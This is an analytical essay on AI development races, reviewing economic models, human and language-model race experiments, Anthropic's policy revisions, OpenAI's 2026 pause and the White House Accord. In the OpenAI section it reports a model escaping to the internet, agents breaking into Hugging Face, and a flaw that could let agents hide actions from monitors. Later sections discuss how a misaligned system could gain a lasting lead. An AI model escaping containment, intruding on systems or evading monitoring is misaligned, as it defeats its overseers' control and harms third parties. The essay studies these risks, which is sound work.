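In Armstrong's model, all the danger comes when the winner finishes its AI. In Gan's (2026) *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, danger instead builds up during development and comes from every developer. The model follows three developers through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers.

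A catastrophe at any one developer ruins all three. If no catastrophe occurs, each developer keeps a valuable business, and one of them also wins a large commercial prize. Arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning the prize. A developer one year ahead of two level rivals wins it 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

Slowing down has two opposite effects on risk. Safety knowledge grows with time, so a slower developer knows more when it reaches each level of capability. But it also spends more months running dangerous systems. In Gan's main scenario the first effect is larger, and the results depend on this. If safety knowledge didn't grow, neither the racing developers nor a rule that applied to all of them would slow development.

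Two forces push developers to go faster than they would if they decided together. The first, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that a developer that speeds up endangers all three businesses but considers only the risk to its own. The second is the contest for the prize. By arriving earlier, a developer takes some of its rivals' chances of winning, but this doesn't benefit the three as a group because one of them will win in any case.

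Gan measures each force by asking how much risk a month's delay must remove before it is worth accepting. The risk here is cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when it is small. If the developers decide together, a month must remove at least r, the monthly cost of waiting for their profits, which Gan sets at 0.25%. For one of N developers racing separately, the hurdle is:

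Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The first term is rN because each developer counts only 1/N of the damage. In the second term, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With N = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%. A racing developer therefore won't accept a month's delay unless it removes about 8.3% of cumulative hazard, which is 33 times the joint hurdle.

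| | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, no contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
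| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Under the common rule, research uses almost none of the developers' computing power, but they still finish in under six years because Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months. The fourth row may be more politically realistic. If the developers can accept only a year's delay, the best common rule still leaves the risk at 47%.

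Requiring more safety work helps less than one might expect because the developers respond by racing harder. If all three must spend 25% of their computing power on safety, they raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk is 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed to the same safety requirement lowers the risk to 4.1%. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits from September 2026, will not slow the race.

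Restraint by one developer doesn't reduce the risk much either. If it alone cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%.

Gan finds that open source could slow the race as much as a common rule. The model assumes an ideal form of open source, in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. No developer can then get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each developer's research also moves all of them forward together. This removes the hazard externality, because each developer then weighs the danger and benefit of its own research in the same proportions as the group would.

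Real releases are further from this ideal than they might look. A developer that publishes six months late keeps a six-month lead, and one that withholds its best findings still has a reason to race. Foreign rivals can also use what a developer publishes, a possibility Gan leaves out, and so can careless newcomers. The result gives good reason to think that secrecy drives part of the race, but not that releasing models would make the world safer.

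### How much of Gan's result is assumed

Gan describes the numbers as a scenario. The 18-month takeoff, the 75% risk and the three developers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend 50% of their computing power on research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that figure. The finding that the contest explains most of the gap between the two hurdles is therefore largely a result of that choice.

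The share of the extra risk that comes from the contest also depends on which of the two forces is removed first. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, while removing it second eliminates only 39%. The forces multiply each other because a developer that counts only a third of the danger needs only a third as much incentive to speed up.

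If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, and the share of the difference explained by the contest, averaged over the two orders, falls from 65% to 44%. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, Gan's method doesn't work, because the developers would use more than half their computing power for research even without a prize to compete for. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risks of 5% to 10%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the surveys don't assume a fast takeoff, but they show that the main scenario is pessimistic.

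The direction of the results is more trustworthy than their size. Racing developers went faster than the common rule would allow in every case Gan reports, including takeoffs of 9 to 36 months. But the common rule maximises the developers' profits, and leaves out customers' losses from waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

### More developers, and racing at a loss

Gan's main scenario splits a fixed amount of danger among the developers, so adding a developer changes only their incentives. If each developer instead adds its own danger, having more developers may lead each to spend less on research. Total risk still rose with each additional developer in the cases Gan calculated, which ranged from one to five developers.

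*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry as a whole puts more into speed and less into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

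They also find that once the market exceeds a critical size, a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet firms keep racing. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, that a firm would suffer the catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on the same critical size. In a market with few firms, more money or computing power can make AGI safer because the firms put some of it into safety. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a small industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

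The two models differ somewhat on whether one developer can make the others slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect rivals to slow down if a firm makes a convincing commitment to caution. In Gan's model, how rivals respond when one developer slows down slightly depends on the size of the prize. With three evenly matched developers, the other two slow down if the prize is worth more than three times each developer's business, and speed up if it is worth less. The scenario's prize is worth exactly three times as much, so a slight slowdown by one developer has no effect on the others. In Gan's model, then, a promise to go slowly may not slow rivals down even if they believe it, and could make them speed up.

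### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a stronger claim, that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when rivals deploy their AI. In this model, first posted in December 2025, two rivals each decide whether to be the first to deploy an AGI worth V. Deploying it costs I. With probability π the system is aligned, and with probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs each rival D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

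- for the leader, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the follower, −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from the catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a rival leads or follows, so leading is better whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where each rival hurries to deploy a system that it expects to make it worse off.

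Suppose deploying an AGI costs 1, the chance that it is aligned is 80%, and each side would lose 20 in a catastrophe. The rivals will race once the AGI is worth 1.25, but deploying it has a negative expected payoff until it is worth 6.25. The range between these values is the suicide region. If the AGI is worth 5, for example, the leader can expect −1 and the follower −4, so both want to lead. A worse catastrophe makes this region larger. If each side would lose 100 instead of 20, the region would extend from 1.25 to 26.25.

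The problem gets worse if a developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. In the same example, if it believes that its own system has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's has 78%, it will race once the AGI is worth 0.75. The more it fears a catastrophe, the more a small difference in safety seems to justify going first. Each rival can believe that its own system is the safer one, though at least one of them will be wrong.

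Tan proposes two remedies. The first is for a regulator to require collateral from whoever deploys first, and to confiscate it if the system has no independent safety certificate. The collateral would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to produce the decision that is best for both rivals together. Tan accepts that this is impossible for a global disaster, although smaller amounts would still help. The second remedy is to share the prize. In the example with a catastrophe cost of 20, the loser would have to receive about 44% of the prize.

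The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if one side waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system, so waiting avoids no harm. But both sides could wait, and each would then get 0, which is better than the −1 or −4 in the example. Tan cites a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment would exceed what a first mover could gain. Tan replies that their model covers the time before a race begins, while in the suicide region the race is already under way.

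*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by racing, whatever the other does. Racing makes a rival more likely to race, so an actor that assumes its rival's speed is fixed will overestimate what it gains by going faster.

### When two firms can pause

A race that has already begun can still stop if the firms can respond to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed, g, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time. Pausing doesn't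 remove the danger at once, because the existing systems remain unsafe until the threshold catches up.

A firm's profits grow at a rate of α from its own development at full speed and shrink at a rate of β from its rival's. In the simplest case, disaster occurs at a constant rate, λ, whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold. If both firms start at the threshold and race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep to the speed of safety progress, which is a fraction g of full speed, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but they face no danger. Both firms do better by racing if λ is smaller than the growth they gain from it, (1 − g)(α − β).

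A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because nothing makes up for its lost progress. Between these two values of λ, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint lasts if both expect it, but if both expect a race, neither gains by slowing down alone, even though both would earn more if both slowed down. Above the higher value, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so an unconditional race can't last.

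With α = 2, β = 1 and safety progress at half of full speed, the two values are 0.5 and 1. A disaster rate of 0.3 produces a race, 0.7 allows either outcome, and 1.2 rules out an unconditional race. Faster safety progress lowers both values, because the firms then lose less growth by slowing down. If safety is already far behind at the start, the leader prefers to keep racing.

Fudenberg and Koh's result undermines Tan's reply. The firms in their model are already developing AI, but a greater danger can still restrain them, because each can see what the other does and respond. A race in progress is therefore not enough to produce the suicide region. There must also be a rival that will deploy regardless of what others do, or one that nobody can observe until it is too late. However, the firms in the model care only about profits, so a danger too small to restrain them could still be unacceptable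 to everyone else.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can see each other's deployed systems but not the more capable ones still in development. A firm can speed up in secret until it deploys its new system. If safety progress runs at half the full speed of development and the delay before deployment is a year, a cheating firm can build a lead equal to six months of full-speed development before its rival notices. The rival can start racing too, but the lead remains. At moderate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough. At low levels even immediate disclosure doesn't help, and at high levels the delay doesn't matter.

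This seems to contradict Armstrong's finding that ignorance is safest, but the two models differ in how often developers choose their safety level. Armstrong's teams choose once, so they can only use information to judge when cutting corners would benefit them. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly, so they can use it to notice a cheat and respond. Their model is a better guide to policy because real developers can change course. Developers may not be able to do so near the end of a race, however, when one of them is about to deploy a system that would decide the outcome. News that a rival is close could then lead them to cut corners, as in Armstrong's model. Tan also expects inspections to calm the early part of a race but provoke a sprint at the end.

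### What the models leave out

None of these models contains a contest between aligned and misaligned systems. In Armstrong's, the race ends when the first AI is built, and the losing teams' systems play no part in what follows. In Gan's and in Fudenberg and Koh's, a catastrophe immediately ruins every developer, even if the other developers have better systems. The models therefore assume that aligned systems can't stop a misaligned one and that nobody can undo the result. They support the claim that competition makes misaligned systems more likely, but they can't be used to show that such a system would defeat its rivals.

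The disaster rates in these models would have to depend on the number and quality of aligned systems to represent the risk that remains after those systems have done their best to prevent a catastrophe. In Gan's main scenario, however, a fourth developer makes the other three race harder and adds nothing to their defences.

In a slightly modified version of Armstrong's model, containment by rival teams' systems nearly halves the risk of disaster. In the original model, five teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' face an 80% risk when μ = 1 and e = 1. Now suppose that the other teams' systems have a 50% chance of containing the winner's AI if it goes wrong, and that every team values this outcome half as much as a success. Because failure is now less bad for them, the teams reduce their safety level from 0.2 to 0.15, and the winner's AI goes wrong 85% of the time. Half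 of these failures are contained, so the risk of disaster is 42.5%. It would have been 40% if the teams had kept their original safety level, so their extra carelessness adds only 2.5 percentage points.

The example uses an invented figure of 50% and assumes that the losing teams' systems are aligned and ready in time. But those teams have taken as few precautions as the winner, so several of their systems may be misaligned too. A race that makes every team less careful makes a failure more likely and leaves fewer aligned systems to contain it.

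## How people, AI models and companies behave in a race

The mathematical models of competition assume that developers work out what serves their interests and then do it, but real people and companies may not. Researchers have tested this by having people, and later language models, play a simple race game. The conduct of AI companies in 2026 provides a rougher test. If competition reduces safety, players should take more risks when a rival does so or when they fall behind, and companies should drop burdensome precautions that their rivals don't take.

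### People in a two-player race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play companies racing to develop a technology. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, who played in pairs. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice one and a half steps. Each round also paid a small amount:

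- If both players chose Safe, each earned 1.0.
- If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2.0.
- If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100, and tied players split it. Players could see each other's previous choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

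A winning or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the earnings from each round. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs. For example, with a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds faced a 20% risk. The losing player faced no risk, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

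The table shows what the first player could expect to win in a nine-round race, assuming that a setback for one tied player doesn't change the other's half of the prize.

| First player | Second player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
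| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

Choosing Unsafe just once against a rival who always chooses Safe raises a player's expected winnings by at least two-thirds, even when the maximum risk is 90%, because a half-step lead wins the whole prize. The rival's winnings drop from 59 to 8.6. When the maximum risk is 10%, two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who always choose Safe, so there is hardly a dilemma.

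Fernández Domingos and Han had publicly registered two predictions, and neither held. One was that people's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would help to predict their choices. The other was that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the rates were practically the same. The researchers later added a 10% treatment, and its players did not choose Unsafe significantly more often either when the researchers analysed the second round onwards.

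The rival's previous move was a much better predictor. If a player in a level race had just chosen Safe and had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe next when the rival had also chosen Safe, that chance would be about 65% if the rival had chosen Unsafe instead.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just chosen Safe, being a full step behind would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. This effect was barely statistically significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when Fernández Domingos and Han left the player's first-round choice out of the analysis. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being behind was estimated to make Unsafe slightly less likely. The researchers found all these patterns by exploring the data after their original predictions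 had failed, and they warn against interpreting them as causal.

The rules of the game also reward players who are behind for taking risks. An Unsafe choice always earns 1.4 more than a Safe one in that round, and a player who finishes behind never suffers a setback. A player with no hope of winning therefore earns the most by choosing Unsafe every time. A real developer far behind the leaders would still face the consequences of its own accident.

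Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which players tend to copy whatever strategies earn the most. Players could always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or open with either one and then copy the rival's last move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed this simulation and found that players chose Unsafe 99% of the time at the lowest risk level, 98% at the middle level and 2% at the highest. Human players' Unsafe choices did not drop so sharply between the middle level, a 60% risk, and the highest, a 90% risk. The original simulation matched the human players best when its players were much less inclined to copy success and changed strategy at random more often. People seem to have responded less to the size of the risk, and more to each other, than payoffs alone would predict.

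### Language models in the same race

Pham, Fernández Domingos, Han and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game, each against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time. The rate was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. People chose it 56% of the time.

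No model behaved like the human group as a whole, even when its average was close. An algorithm that grouped similar games found eleven common patterns of play, and people produced all eleven. Claude Opus 5's games all fell into two of these patterns, and in each, both players begin by choosing Safe. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, but more than half of its games fitted none of the patterns. Pairing each model with a copy of itself probably explains some of the models' narrower range of play, because two copies are more likely to make the same first choice than two strangers are.

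The factors that best predicted an Unsafe choice also differed between models. The rival's previous move carried about half of the predictive weight for both people and Claude Sonnet 5. The gap in progress mattered most for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk mattered most for two of the Gemini models. Discouraging Unsafe choices would therefore require different measures for different models.

One sentence describing the company's executive could have a larger effect than the state of the race. In games with three to five players and no such description, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. Describing the executive as cautious cut the leader's rate to 6%. Describing the executive as risk-loving raised it to 63%, higher than the 50% rate for a model in last place with the same kind of executive. If companies let AI systems make such decisions, the companies'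 instructions could matter more than the pressure of the race.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this most thoroughly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. When the researchers kept the rules but changed the story, its rate of Unsafe choices ranged from 0% to about 33%. Larger models may follow the game better, but the researchers describe all their behavioural findings as exploratory.

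### From players to companies

The human experiment shows that people in a race may take risks that their general attitude to risk doesn't explain, and suggests that risk-taking can spread from one player to the other. It can't show how often this happens in AI companies. A setback ruins only the player who suffers it, so the game leaves out the shared catastrophe in Gan's and Tan's models. Players know the exact odds of a setback, whereas a developer rarely knows whether a skipped test would have found anything. An Unsafe choice always makes a player 50% faster, while a company that skimps on safety may lose time repairing the damage. The players also have no customers, regulators or staff who might resign.

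These omissions don't all bias the result in the same direction. Courts and customers give companies reasons for caution that the players lack. But most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company, whereas a player bears the whole loss from a setback.

The players' reactions to their rivals seem the most likely result to carry over to companies. They could also favour safety, since players were more likely to switch to Safe after a rival had chosen it. Anthropic (2026) claims that something similar happened in the industry. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Anthropic had hoped for this "race to the top", though the timing alone doesn't prove that its example caused it.

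### Anthropic's change of policy

In the original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

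Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason, similar to the one in the mathematical models, is that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

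This is good evidence that competition can weaken a company's safety commitments, because the company itself gives competition as the reason. But the players in the experiment were reacting to a move their rival had already made. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and gave up the commitment in advance so that it wouldn't be bound by it later.

Anthropic had other reasons besides competition for changing its policy. In its announcement, it said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place. The research organisation RAND had described its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research group on AI governance,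 also reports that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, because crossing one could trigger very costly measures or even a pause.

Anthropic seems to have kept or dropped precautions according to their cost. In May 2025 it put its third level of safeguards in place, mainly against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, without waiting for its rivals and, by its own account, at reasonable cost. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy keeps those protections but does not promise that the company will meet the industry-wide standards alone. Competition therefore need not eliminate safety measures, but it may limit how much a company will spend on them by itself.

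The new policy also contains commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic will aim to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still includes an appendix of such commitments. This resembles the strategy of copying a rival's last move. In the game, two players who use that strategy stay Safe only if both open with Safe. Similarly, two companies may never start following the recommendations if each waits for proof that the other is doing so.

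Critics and supporters disagree about how much Anthropic gave up in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by a person who had pushed for the change, replies that the old policy was never fully binding, because Anthropic could always revise it and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for making the promise seem firmer than it was.

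Both accounts support the view that a company's voluntary promise is weak protection in a race. Either competition helped to end a firm commitment, or the commitment was never firm and restrained the company less to begin with. The change removed a possible future burden on Anthropic and put it at no visible disadvantage against its rivals, so the change doesn't show whether a company that kept such a promise would fall behind.

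### OpenAI's pause

In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company paused training of its most capable models for safety reasons while its rivals continued. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it tightened security, blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October.

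The pause lasted a month at most, but it shows that a leading developer will accept some delay after a sufficiently alarming failure.

The pause doesn't seem to have weakened OpenAI's position. The company released a new flagship model in November, at about the same time as its main rivals. That is only weak evidence, because the model might have come sooner or been better without the pause. The pause was also too short to show how much half a year of restraint would set a company back.

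OpenAI had reasons of its own to stop, apart from any wish to make the race safer. It had been reviewing its models' activity since July, when a large number of its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Another escape could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. Like the setback in the game, these would harm the company itself, so it had reason to avoid them even without concern for anyone else. A danger without such warning signs, or one that would mostly harm outsiders, might not have led to a pause.

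Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the pause improved safety. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research said on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

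### The White House Accord

An agreement among rivals could make restraint cheaper, because no company would have to slow down alone. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release
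- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an external auditor that checks the same thing independently
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees the auditors' reports.

The Accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding", but as Mondaq notes, it sets no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge and creates no system of government certification. It also doesn't set technical standards for the audits. A company that broke its word would risk embarrassment, and perhaps stricter rules later.

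Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have since agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have board committees review compliance by the same date. Outsiders can check these promises, at least in part, which makes them more useful than the original page.

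The Accord puts no limit on how fast a company develops its models, and Gan expects that it won't slow the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back because each can see what the other is doing. The Accord's auditors will check whether controls work, but they don't have to tell one company how far another has got. The signatories will meet regularly to develop standards, which might build some trust, depending on what they choose to share.

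The Accord also lacks some of the developers that matter most to the argument about a single misaligned system. No Chinese developer signed it, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports criticism that the controls don't seem to apply to the broader industry. Better controls at six large American companies would lower the chance that one of their systems is misaligned, but would do nothing about a careless developer elsewhere.

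### Expert opinion on competitive pressure

Many specialists take the danger of competition seriously. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see each other's reasons and can change their answers. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk, each judging severity only for risks in their own field.

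The experts rated competition, dangerous AI capabilities, and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks as the most severe risks, each averaging 3.49 out of 5. They estimated a 16.6% chance that competition would lead to catastrophic harm by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were, and a 7% chance if companies and governments made practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. This was one of the largest reductions for any risk, so the experts may think competitive pressure is fairly easy to relieve. Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with high estimates had more room to fall, and that the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

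The survey counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses as a catastrophe, and a race could cause losses on that scale through ordinary faulty products, so these figures do not measure the chance that people lose control of AI. When the researchers asked all the experts to name their three greatest concerns, competition was not among the five most common answers. Still, the survey suggests that worry about racing extends well beyond the people who build models of it.

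### Liability and the demand for reliable systems

Competition can also reward safety. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that companies may cut corners for fear of their rivals but deny that this always happens, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Saeri and colleagues likewise suggest liability rules and compulsory insurance, which would make developers pay for harm that now falls on others.

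The race game suggests how strong such rules would have to be. An Unsafe choice earns 1.4 more than a Safe one in each round, but a fine of 1.5 would not be enough to deter it, because one Unsafe choice in an otherwise Safe nine-round race also wins the player the whole prize instead of half. After allowing for the risk of a setback, the total gain is between 40 and 50, depending on the treatment, and the fine would have to be at least that large. When a small lead wins everything, a penalty has to match the value of winning as well as the money saved on safety. If several companies can prosper side by side, a much smaller penalty may be enough.

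The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts reports that the administration's new Super Intelligence Task Force will consider whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies to account. A court could make a company pay for a break-in by its AI agents, and that prospect may already influence companies' decisions. But a court could not collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupted the company or destroyed the court. Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, because insurers charge for the risk beforehand, but no insurer could cover a global disaster either.

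Customers want reliable systems regardless of what courts do. A bank that wants an AI system to handle payments has good reason to pay for one that doesn't break into other companies' computers. The game assumes that Unsafe development is faster, but if buyers' preference for dependable products were worth half a step per round to safe developers, the two choices would advance a player equally.

Customers can reward only the reliability they see, and a misaligned system could satisfy them for years. Their demand for reliability therefore gives developers a strong reason to fix failures that show up in ordinary use, but much less reason to look for aims that a system would reveal only after it had gained more power.

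## When an early lead becomes a lasting advantage

Competition may put a misaligned system ahead, but a leading system can fall behind within months. To outpace its aligned rivals by becoming more capable, a misaligned system has to keep its lead for a long time or use a short lead to do something the others can't reverse. Its chances depend on how capability grows and how quickly rivals can copy the leader.

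### First-mover advantage and decisive strategic advantage

A developer has a first-mover advantage when reaching a capability before others helps it stay ahead. For example, the first company with an AI system that can do an accountant's job can sign up customers while it has no competition and spend the revenue on computing power. But rivals also benefit from the leader going first, because they see which methods worked without paying for the leader's failed experiments.

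A decisive strategic advantage is far larger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as a level of advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016). It is an ability that its holder may never use. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo notes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that the holder might be too cautious or too ethical to try to take over the world, or might try and fail.

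*Against racing to AGI* questions the common assumption that whoever first builds AI of a certain level will dominate everyone else. It imagines AI improving through many small levels, where a developer at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, the size of a developer's lead matters more than being first to any particular level.

### How the growth law decides what a lead is worth

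If capability doubles every four months, a three-month lead makes the leader's system about 1.7 (2^(3/4)) times as capable as a rival's. If capability doubled every month, the same lead would make it 8 (2³) times as capable.

The rival's three-month lag may shrink when progress speeds up. If cheaper chips speed up both developers on the same day, the leader's system remains 1.7 times as capable as the rival's, but the rival needs about 23 days to reach the leader's current level. But if each developer's own AI speeds up its research once it is good enough, the leader speeds up three months before the rival does. The lag then stays at three months, and the leader's system becomes 8 times as capable as the rival's.

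More generally, suppose a system's capability, x, grows at a rate that depends only on x. The leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1.0. The table compares three growth laws, with time in arbitrary units.

| Growth law | Leader at t = 0.9 | Follower at t = 0.9 | Leader's capability relative to follower's | Follower's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = √x | 2.25 | 2.10 | 1.07 | 0.098 |
| dx/dt = x | 2.71 | 2.46 | 1.10 | 0.095 |
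| dx/dt = x² | 110 | 10 | 11 | 0.091 |

Under the third law, capability at time t is x₀/(1 − x₀t), where x₀ is the starting value. At t = 0.9, the leader, which started at 1.1, reaches 1.1/0.01, or 110. The follower, which started at 1, reaches 1/0.1, or 10. The leader started 10% ahead and now has 11 times the follower's capability.

The three laws differ in the power of x. When the power is 1, both systems grow by the same percentage, so their ratio stays constant. When it is below 1, the more capable system grows by a smaller percentage, and the ratio shrinks towards 1. When it is above 1, the more capable system grows by a larger percentage, and the ratio keeps rising. Whether an initial lead becomes trivial or enormous therefore depends on the power, which nobody knows very precisely.

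The follower's delay stays constant under every growth law. Under the third law, the follower also reaches 110, at t = 0.991, which is 33 days after the leader if one unit of time is a year. In the formula, the leader's capability becomes infinite at t = 0.909, which can't happen in reality. Something will slow the growth, and the follower will approach the same limit about a month after the leader. Explosive growth alone therefore gives the leader only a short period of great superiority, and the lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses that period to hold its rivals back.

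### What extends a lead and what erodes it

A lead grows most directly when a developer's AI speeds up its AI research. The developer can use its best system internally before releasing it, which gives its researchers better help than researchers elsewhere have. But it has to keep the resulting discoveries secret to preserve its lead, and discoveries spread when researchers publish papers or move to a competitor.

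Rivals can also copy the system itself. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which it may be able to get as an ordinary customer. Theft is even faster. *Against racing to AGI* cites a five-level security scale whose top level would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. People generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 4 or 5 would take more than a few months of fixes. In the third row of the table, a follower that stole the leader's system at t = 0.9 would jump from 10 to 110, erasing the lead. It would still need the chips and the skill to run and improve what it stole.

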